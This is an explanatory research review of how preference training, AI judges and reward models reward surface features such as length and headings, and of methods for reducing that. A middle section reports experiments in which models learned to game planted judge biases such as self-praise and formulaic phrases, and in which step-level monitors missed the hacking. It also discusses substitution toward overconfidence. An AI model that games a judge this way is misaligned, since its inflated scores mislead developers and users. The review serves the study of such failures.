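Yue and Vance did not test open-ended answers. They considered a task with open-ended requests but trained no models on it, because the judges' mistaken rejections did not cluster in particular categories and the task therefore could not test the mechanism. Their training and test questions were also much alike, with the same instruction to answer in a few words. The 0.67 figure measures how far length spreads from one set of trivia questions to another, and the share that would spread from arithmetic to letters could be much smaller.

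The explanation for their result applies more widely. A model can write more words in answer to almost any question, whereas the verdict that Rome is the capital of the Roman Republic is useful for only one. By the same logic, a judge's isolated mistake about one letter should do little harm to other letters, while a consistent preference for headings should affect them too. If so, withholding the pairs on which a judge contradicts itself mostly removes the less harmful errors.

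The experiment by Yin and colleagues gives more direct evidence on open-ended answers. Two of their runs used the same web questions and differed only in the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model made the median AlpacaEval answer about 20% longer and raised the length-controlled win rate by 12.7 points, although neither run included chat prompts in training. The reward model's preferences thus affected open-ended answers through training on questions that had reference answers. When the training prompts were mathematics problems, the same replacement made AlpacaEval answers slightly shorter, so whether answers got longer or shorter depended on the prompts as well as the scorer.

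### Why answers grew longer in one study and shorter in the other

Yue and Vance deliberately rewarded extra words in eight of their runs, while the mathematics verifier in the other study gave no reward for them. The prompts in that study instructed the model to reason step by step and then put the final answer in a box. A base model that keeps writing past the answer or never reaches one can't earn the reward reliably.

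In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the habit of answering and then stopping probably spread from mathematics training to chat. The training had little effect on the length of mathematics answers, which stayed between 433 and 557 tokens in every run, compared with 466 for the base model, but answers to AlpacaEval prompts became shorter. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the starting models also differed, since the instruct models in Yue and Vance's study could already finish an answer.

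On this reading, the remaining rankings can push the unranked answers in either direction. A developer who withholds open-ended rankings should therefore check how the form of open-ended answers changes, and not assume that it will stay the same or that shorter answers are free of surface habits.

### A small preference in the remaining comparisons

A verifier's labels depend only on correctness, but correct answers may still differ from incorrect ones in length, for example because they show more steps. Suppose the longer answer wins 55% of the comparisons that remain ranked. A model that could use only length would learn a weight on "longer" of

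$$\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

A model that recognises correctness well would probably learn a smaller weight on length. The imbalance here is smaller than in the open preference datasets mentioned earlier, where the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of comparisons.

The table compares this with ranking everything. It uses a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 verifiable pairs, where the longer answer wins 55%, and 1,000 open-ended pairs, where it wins 70%. It assumes that the model gives length the same weight on every prompt. The last column shows how often the model would prefer a shorter letter with better advice, if the better advice would win 65% of comparisons between letters of equal length.

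| Pairs the developer ranks | Longer answer wins | Weight on length | Shorter, better letter wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended only | 70% | 0.85 | 44% |
| Both kinds | 62.5% | 0.51 | 53% |
| Verifiable only | 55% | 0.20 | 60% |

Leaving out the open-ended pairs cuts the weight by more than half compared with training on both kinds. The remaining 0.20 equals the weight left in the earlier example, where a developer added three ties for every biased pair.

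Even a weight of 0.20 can change what the model writes. In DPO with β at 0.1, a model that fit this weight completely would be about 7.4 times as likely to write the longer of two otherwise equally likely letters as the shorter one. If only 0.67 of the weight carried over, the factor would be about 3.8. Both figures are illustrative because real runs usually stop short of a complete fit and the 0.67 comes from a different task and measure.

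A neural network could also learn to use length on mathematics problems and ignore it in letters, in which case none of the weight on length would carry over. If some did, leaving the letters unranked would not correct it, whereas training on ties would help.

If the shorter answer instead won 55% of the verifiable comparisons, the same calculation would give a weight of −0.20. The letters could then lose a useful explanation only because short solutions tended to be correct.

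### When a reward model trained on verifiable pairs scores letters

If a developer leaves open-ended pairs out of a reward model's training data but later uses the model on every prompt, open-ended answers still get ranked, because scoring two answers ranks them. The ranking then comes from a reward model that was never trained on comparisons between open-ended answers, so its errors on them have not been corrected.

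Suppose the reward model gives a weight of 2.0 to being correct and 0.2 to being longer. On arithmetic, a short correct answer leads a long wrong one by 1.8, for a predicted win rate of 86%, so the length weight does little harm. Two letters to a brother have no final answer to check. If the reward model rates them equally on correctness, the longer letter always gets the higher score, even though its predicted win rate is only 55%.

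Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring answer, however narrow that lead is. GRPO also discards the size of the lead, because it rescales the scores within each group. If the letters' scores differ only because of length, training favours the longer letters as strongly as it would with a weight of 2.0.

A real reward model has many more than two features. It starts from a language model trained on many letters, and training on mathematics may teach it to reward relevance or clear reasoning, which would also help it score letters. How much this happens is an open question, because the experiments described here used reward models trained on general preference data. To withhold open-ended rankings consistently, a developer would have to keep the letters out of the reward model's training data, reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection.

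### The cost for a model that is already an assistant

Most of the figures from Yin and colleagues' experiment come from base models, and any training helps a base model answer properly. The team also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already post-trained. Training it on mathematics with a verifier raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard win rate from 26.0 to 27.2. Training it on chat prompts with the reward model raised these win rates to 35.1 and 45.9. For this model, when open-ended answers were left unranked, their quality stayed about the same by the judge's standard.

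An earlier gain can also shrink once training stops using rankings. Further training the chat-trained Qwen model on mathematics with a verifier lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard win rate held steady. Further training on the more varied web questions lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by less than a point.

Yin and Shi, who also worked on the controlled experiment, make another comparison in *From Individual to Common* (2026). They took 10,000 verifiable and 10,000 non-verifiable examples from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 instruct model on each set. They used SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length.

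| Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.7 | 19.6 |
| Verifiable | 43.9 | 14.0 |
| Non-verifiable | 53.2 | 12.8 |

The non-verifiable pairs improved chat performance by 15.5 points and the verifiable ones by 6.2, again as measured by an AI judge. "Verifiable" describes only the prompts. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model's scores, even for mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show what labels from a verifier would have achieved.

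Training on either set also made the model worse at mathematics, so restricting preference training to verifiable prompts did not prevent that decline. In the controlled experiment, by contrast, every reinforcement-learning run that started from a Qwen base model improved the model's mathematics. One likely reason for the difference is that those runs trained the model on its own scored answers, while UltraFeedback's answers came from other models.

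### Withholding only the disputed pairs

A developer can also withhold some open-ended rankings and keep the rest. Yin and Shi tested this on their own dataset of 10,000 open-ended prompts, each with two answers written by GPT-4o. Two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, agreed on the better answer in about 63% of the pairs. The table shows the model's win rate, averaged over AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, for different ways of using the pairs.

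| What the researchers did with the pairs | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.6 |
| Imitated one answer from each pair, chosen at random | 46.5 |
| Labelled every pair at random | 46.4 |
| Ranked only the pairs on which both reward models agreed | 55.9 |
| Ranked those pairs and labelled the rest at random | 54.6 |
| Ranked every pair with Skywork-Reward | 56.4 |
| Ranked every pair with ArmoRM | 54.7 |

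Leaving out the pairs on which the reward models disagreed barely lowered the judged score. Replacing all the rankings with imitation lowered it by about 8 to 10 points. Labeling every pair at random, which is roughly equivalent to recording them all as ties, did no better than imitation. Most of the judged gain therefore came from the rankings, mainly those on which the reward models agreed.

Making the filter stricter by requiring a third reward model or AI judge to agree left 4,000 pairs and lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 52.2 to 50.8. Requiring a fourth left 3,000 pairs and lowered it to 46.7. Yin and Shi attribute the decline to the shortage of data.

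The filter only partly kept out a surface preference for longer answers. Training on all of Skywork-Reward's rankings made the model's AlpacaEval answers 34% longer on average, while training on ArmoRM's rankings of the same pairs made them 10% shorter. Training on only the rankings where the two reward models agreed made answers 17% longer, half the increase from Skywork-Reward's rankings.

Requiring scorers to agree also can't remove a preference they all share. In Yue and Vance's experiment, a majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, still led the two models to refuse to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could previously name, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers.

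### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to withhold only the open-ended rankings and hold everything else fixed. The nearest is a pair of runs by Yin and colleagues. One trained on 5,000 mathematics prompts with a verifier, and the other replaced half of them with chat prompts scored by the reward model. The mixed run had higher win rates on AlpacaEval (46.5 against 29.9) and Arena-Hard (76.3 against 64.2), and slightly better accuracy on MATH500 (81.0 against 79.8). Withholding the chat rankings may therefore have lowered win rates by 12 to 17 points without improving mathematics, but the mixed run also had half as many mathematics prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rankings.

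A cleaner test would train every model on the same verifiable comparisons and add open-ended rankings for only some of the models. Since those models would also get more training, another group could train on the same open-ended pairs labelled as ties. Researchers would need to track length, headings and expressions of uncertainty in the models' open-ended answers, and have people rate how useful the answers were. Larger models would also be worth testing, since all the models trained in these three studies had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

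## Can open-ended answers be ranked with less reward for surface?

Developers can rank open-ended answers with less reward for surface features such as headings and length. They can ask the judge narrower questions, compare answers with one another, label answers by which model wrote them, or correct a bias they already know about. Each of these methods prevents only some of the ways that surface features can win a comparison.

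### How a rubric turns criteria into a score

A rubric is a list of written criteria. A judge checks an answer against each one, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. A rubric for the letter to the brother might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A, in plain prose | Letter B, under headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly refuses the loan | 4 | Yes | Yes |
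| Gives an honest reason | 3 | Yes | No |
| Does not blame the brother | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Ends on something other than money | 1 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 0.9 | 0.7 |

No criterion mentions headings, so they can't earn points directly, but they can still sway the judge's decision on a criterion. If letter B has two vague sentences under a heading that implies a reason will follow, a careless judge may mark the second criterion as met, and letter B would then score 1.0 and win.

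A rubric also can't rank two letters that both meet every criterion, and a criterion may itself reward form. For example, "Explains the decision thoroughly" would favour longer letters even with a perfect judge.

The criteria usually have to be specific to the prompt. Writing them would be a lot of work for human experts, so developers often have a language model do it. For *RankBuffer* (2026), a training method that also compares answers with one another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote three to five weighted criteria for each prompt.

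### What happens when a model trains against a rubric

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here *r*_true is the answer's true quality, *B* is the total effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. The researchers define reward hacking as training that raises the average of *B* while average true quality stays level or falls. With a real judge, nobody can observe *r*_true or separate one bias from another, so they added a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second judge checked only for a chosen surface feature, and answers with that feature received a bonus of 0.5.

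In the loan example, suppose the planted feature is self-praise. Adding a line to letter B about how well it handles a delicate subject would raise its score from 0.7 to 1.2, above letter A's 0.9.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions (VerInstruct) and one for health questions (HealthBench). They planted four preferences in each, for particular words, a fixed format, phrases that bless the reader, and self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table gives IFBench scores for the VerInstruct models and HealthBench scores for the others. Models trained without a planted preference scored 33.3 on IFBench and 47.4 on HealthBench.

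| Prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio before hacking | Training step when hacking began | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

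The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. Within each set of prompts, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, so the model soon produces it often enough to encounter the bonus. Three runs per set are only weak evidence for a trend. If the trend holds, length would be one of the first features a model exploits, since thorough answers tend to be longer.

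A low ratio delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. Self-praise was much less common in successful answers, but the models eventually learned it, and it lowered test scores the most. The researchers suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the model rarely produced the rewarded feature and needed more training to find it.

Someone relying only on an AI-judged benchmark could easily have missed the damage. After training on VerInstruct, the model that learned self-praise scored almost 10 points lower on IFBench than the model trained without a planted preference, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge (10.5 versus 8.5).

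These results show that a judge's bias can dominate training even when the judge follows a rubric, but not how often this happens with real judges. The bonus was large, given that the researchers counted a rubric score above 0.5 as a success, although models discovered the features in the same order with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The researchers also used the rubric judge's score as a proxy for true quality, so they didn't measure any biases in that score.

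The researchers also built a detector, a language-model agent that compares answers from early and late in training without seeing the planted bonus. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Self-praise in a single letter may look like a quirk, but it is much easier to recognise as a problem when a growing share of letters contain it. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

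### Four criteria in Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5 is a family of open models from a group of Swiss universities and research institutions. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe using general criteria instead of a separate rubric for each prompt. They collected 6,236,159 answers from 24 models to about 260,000 prompts, which ranged from mathematics and code to ordinary chat.

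Qwen3-235B, a judge model with 235 billion parameters, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each quality, the researchers averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, probabilities of 0.2 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5 give a score of 4.1. They averaged the four scores, then paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. After filtering, 245,898 pairs remained, with an average score gap of 3.77 points out of a possible 4.

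Scores on four criteria aren't necessarily independent. In a separate collection of 60,829 prompts and 30 models, the correlations between pairs of scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. Hard prompts and weak models lower all four scores together, which inflates these figures. Removing the average effects of each prompt and model reduced the correlations to between 0.64 and 0.75. With these correlations averaging 0.69, about 77% of the remaining variation in the four scores lies along one shared dimension. The reason could be that truthful answers also tend to be helpful, or that the judge bases all four scores on one overall impression.

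Xu and colleagues concluded that one criterion was enough and used only helpfulness in the later, online stage of training. But criteria that correlate strongly can still differ in how much they reward style. The researchers tested each criterion on RM-Bench, and the table shows how accurately the judge picked the right answer.

| Judge and criterion | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
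|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, helpfulness | 88.5% | 81.7% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, instruction following | 87.8% | 81.7% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, honesty | 85.5% | 82.2% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, truthfulness | 82.2% | 82.3% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, helpfulness | 85.4% | 83.7% | 80.9% |

When the same judge rated truthfulness instead of helpfulness, style barely affected its accuracy. This is probably because the helpfulness instructions reserve the highest ratings for extensive or in-depth answers, although they also call for concision, while the truthfulness instructions cover only errors. The smaller, newer Qwen3.6-27B was much less sensitive to style even when rating helpfulness, and Xu and colleagues chose it for the online stage.

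A narrow criterion helps when it covers what matters about an answer. Truthfulness works for ranking answers to factual questions, but two drafts of a letter to a brother may be equally truthful and differ mainly in tact.

Training on the judge's scores did improve content that a program can check. In one experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model learned from pairs of its own answers, which the judge ranked for helpfulness, and its IFEval score rose from 80.2 to 86.1. Reinforcement learning with a verifier raised the score from 80.2 to 85.8.

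The results for chat are harder to interpret. Preference training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4 while its average answer grew from 253 to 495 tokens. Its answers had averaged 367 tokens before an earlier stage shortened them, so part of that growth restored lost length. Its scores for following instructions stayed within a point, so the extra words didn't make it worse at that. We can't tell from the AI judge's preference whether they made its advice better.

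### Comparing answers within a group

When a judge scores answers one at a time, several often get nearly the same score. Comparing the answers with one another doesn't require a consistent numerical scale.

In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) divide a group of answers into random pairs and show each pair to the judge in both orders. If the two verdicts conflict, the method records a tie and leaves both answers out of the training update. Swapping the order does not remove a consistent preference for headings, so that preference still affects training.

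Losing answers receive a reward of −γ, where γ is a constant. Winners receive

$$\gamma \cdot \frac{\text{length of the shortest winner}}{\text{length of this winner}}$$

Suppose eight letters form four pairs and one pair ends in a tie. If the three winners have 100, 150 and 200 words, they earn γ, 0.67γ and 0.5γ. A letter gains from being short only if it wins its comparison, so the model can't earn rewards for shortness alone. But the method ranks the winners by length without comparing them with each other, so the 200-word letter earns the least of the three even if it contains the best advice.

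Cao and colleagues add a reward for answers whose embeddings lie far from the average of their subgroup, to keep the model from writing the same reply repeatedly. They trained models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to play characters. They report 30% more distinct clusters of responses, and better role-playing than with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. A character's voice depends partly on wording, so these results may not carry over to advice.

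*RankBuffer* produces a complete ranking with fewer comparisons. For each prompt, it stores a few earlier answers in order of quality, usually starting with four. The judge places each new answer in that order, and ranks new answers against one another only if they fall in the same position. The method then adds some new answers to the stored list, so the list can cover a wider range of quality as the model improves.

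With eight answers, RankBuffer gives the worst a reward of −1 and the best a reward of 1, and spaces the rest evenly between them. Qwen3-8B, trained this way on 1,000 prompts, averaged 57.3 over four benchmarks, 3.83 points higher than with the best method that scored answers separately. RankBuffer nearly matched the strongest competing ranking method while using less than half as many judge tokens.

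More than half of the 3.83-point lead came from AlpacaEval, where RankBuffer scored 82.8 against 74.2. On WritingBench, the lead was only 1.1 points. The same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged the answers during training and on all four benchmarks. The gains therefore show that the method is efficient at producing answers this judge prefers, but not that another reader would find more substance in them.

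If eight letters differ only in incidental phrasing, Cao and colleagues' method can discard the pairs on which the judge contradicts itself. RankBuffer always assigns eight distinct ranks, and the reward differs by 0.29 between neighbouring ranks, however small the difference in quality. Scoring each letter separately has an advantage here, because eight identical scores would produce no update.

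### Labelling answers by their source

A developer can rank answers without judging the texts by always preferring a stronger model's answer to a weaker one's, as in the Olmo 3 data. This approach relies on the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to the hypothesis, a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what it can already write. For example, it could learn to write better letters from a mediocre letter paired with a poor one, provided that errors in the labels don't obscure the difference.

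Because no judge reads the answers, no judge's preference for headings can affect the labels. But the two models' writing habits can. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove that with a fixed pair of models, any habit that differs between them helps to predict the label. Suppose the strong model uses a feature such as headings with probability *p_c* and the weak model with probability *p_r*. Someone who sees only this feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

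$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the strong model uses headings in 70% of answers and the weak one in 30%, then in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs only the strong model's answer has headings, and in 9% only the weak model's does. In the other 42%, both or neither have headings, so the guesser picks at random and is right half the time. Guessing that the answer with headings is the strong model's is therefore right in 49% + 21% = 70% of pairs.

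An average over all prompts can hide the problem. Suppose the strong model uses headings in 80% of its coding answers and 20% of its letters, while the weak model uses them in 40% of its coding answers and 60% of its letters. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, each model uses headings half the time, so headings seem uninformative. But a model in training can usually distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so it can learn to add headings to coding answers and avoid them in letters. Each rule identifies the chosen answer 70% of the time.

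Real pairs of models differ this much in length. The last column applies the earlier calculation of the weight a model would learn if length were its only feature.

| Source of chosen and rejected answers | Chosen answer longer | Implied weight on "longer" |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by an AI judge | 55.3% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | 1.49 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 87.0% | 1.90 |
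| Olmo 2 7B and 1B | 47.7% | −0.09 |

Length doesn't reveal which model in the Olmo pair wrote an answer, but formatting might. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the chosen answers to school mathematics problems from features such as bold type and hash marks, without using length. Given a random chosen answer and a random rejected one, it scored the chosen one higher 83% of the time for one of the two pairs of models tested and 100% of the time for the other.

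They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on the same prompts with answers from different sources. With the original answers, which came from many models and an AI judge, its average score over four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. With answers from single pairs of models, it fell by 0.14 points on average. None of the four benchmarks relies on an AI judge's preferences, so this comparison is better evidence about content than a win rate would be.

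During training, the models learned to predict the labels of single-pair data about 27 percentage points more accurately, even though their benchmark scores improved less. We would expect this if they had learned to recognise the source of an answer instead of its quality. But a consistent gap in quality could also make labels easier to predict, and the researchers did not remove the style differences to see whether performance recovered.

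They tested the explanation indirectly by drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge. The average gain rose for three of the four models they trained, including Gemma 2 2B, where it went from 0.82 to 2.00 points. But they had sorted the nine models into tiers using three benchmarks, including IFEval, and some of the largest gains were on IFEval. Better ordering of the models could therefore explain some of the improvement they attribute to variety.

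Apertus 1.5 shows that an answer's source can also predict whether it was chosen when a judge rates answers from a pool of models. Half of its 24 models came from the Qwen family, as did the judge. Based on the shares that Xu and colleagues report, Qwen models wrote 76% of the chosen answers and 14% of the rejected ones. By the formula above, guessing that the Qwen answer is the chosen one would be right about 81% of the time. Three small models from other families wrote 73% of the rejected answers. The Qwen answers may well have been better, but the pairs also reward whatever else those models have in common. The judge wrote 21.6% of the chosen answers, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that it favored its own.

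This problem disappears when both answers come from the model being trained, as in Apertus's online stage, because neither answer carries the habits of a different source. But a judge then has to rank them, so the judge's own preferences affect the ranking again. The hypothesis has also worked better than the single-pair results suggest. According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo 3 developers found that source labels and judge labels complemented each other.

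### Correcting a known bias

If a developer knows that a score rewards length, the obvious remedy is to take that reward away. One method subtracts a penalty for each token from the reward model's score. Another estimates how much the score rises with length on a set of test answers, then subtracts that amount. For DPO, developers can divide each implicit reward by the answer's length:

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

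Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer. Without this change, a small increase in the probability of every token adds up to a larger implicit reward for a longer answer.

Xu and colleagues compared DPO's ordinary loss with its length-normalised loss on an earlier 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. Over 16 benchmarks, most with answer keys, the best run gained 4.1 points with the ordinary loss and 5.5 with the length-normalised loss. The length-normalised run scored lower on AlpacaEval (30.2 against 37.7) but higher on IFEval (64.1 against 58.0). The correction seems to have made the answers somewhat less appealing to an AI judge but better at following instructions. It doesn't guarantee short answers, since the first stage of preference training for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 used the same loss and doubled the average answer length.

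Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the reward

$$\tilde{R} = R_{\text{model}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

With λ at 8, cutting an answer from 300 tokens to 200 reduces the penalty by 8 points. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, where it has to write answers to factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

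Deleting a hedge makes an answer shorter and more confident, as when the model cuts the first half of "I may be misreading him, but I think your brother will understand." The reward model may also have rewarded such deletions, if it had the bias against uncertain answers that Fein and colleagues found.

A small calculation shows how optimization can move from one feature of an answer to another. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of content, length and confidence, which vary independently among the starting model's answers and follow standard normal distributions. A KL divergence of 2 from the starting model allows the features' averages to shift by a combined distance of 2 standard deviations, and the reward rises most when each feature shifts in proportion to its weight.

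| Feature | Weight in the reward | Shift when length counts | Shift after removing length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| Length | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.25 |

At the same KL divergence, removing length from the reward improves content but also makes answers more confident. Readers benefit only if the better content outweighs the harm from the extra confidence. If training uses a fixed KL penalty instead of a fixed divergence, removing length would not affect features independent of it. Confidence could still rise if shorter answers tend to be more confident, for example because the model drops its hedges.

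Lamparth and colleagues distinguish several outcomes of correcting a biased reward. The correction can improve quality without affecting other biases, improve quality while shifting another bias, replace one bias with another (substitution), or remove something useful and lower quality (overcorrection). They prove that a developer can't use a fixed set of test answers to distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. Two corrected rewards can agree on all of those answers and still disagree on the answers the model will write after training.

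The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to certify success, though some of the corrections may have worked. To test a correction, they recommend optimising at least two different models against the corrected reward, either by training them or with best-of-n sampling, and then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) of the resulting answers.

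The experiment with single pairs of models could be another case of substitution. Curci and colleagues used the length-normalised loss in all their runs, yet the models gained little, possibly because formatting was still available as a cue. They did not compare this loss with the ordinary one, so the length correction may not have contributed to the small gains.

### Labour, remaining biases and evidence

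The four approaches differ most in what someone has to know or decide before training.

| Approach | Human labour | Biases that remain | Evidence on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | Writing criteria, or checking those that a model writes | Features that sway the judge on a criterion, or that a criterion asks for | Apertus 1.5 improved on program-checked instructions |
| Comparison within a group | Choosing a judge and its instructions | Any preference that the judge holds in both orders | RankBuffer's gains rely on the judge it trained with |
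| Labels by source | Choosing the models | Any habit that distinguishes the stronger model | Single pairs gave almost no average gain, and more models helped somewhat |
| Correcting a known bias | Identifying the bias and checking for others | Biases that nobody measured | Length-normalised DPO helped, while a length penalty lowered factual accuracy |

Source labels need the least labour because nobody has to read the answers, but that also means they don't separate better advice from the stronger model's usual layout. Rubrics let people say most directly what a good answer contains, though this advantage shrinks if a language model writes the criteria and nobody checks them.

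A developer can combine these approaches because they act at different points. Criteria determine what the judge looks for, group comparison turns the judge's verdicts into rewards, and a length correction adjusts those rewards. RankBuffer, for example, gives its judge a rubric, and Cao and colleagues adjust their pairwise rewards for length. A combination still needs testing as a whole, because correcting one part can change which feature the model exploits.

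The evidence isn't enough to rank the four approaches by effectiveness, because the experiments used different starting models, prompts and tests. The clearest improvements in content were on tasks with checkable answers. For a task like writing a letter to a brother, a developer would still need people to read the results.
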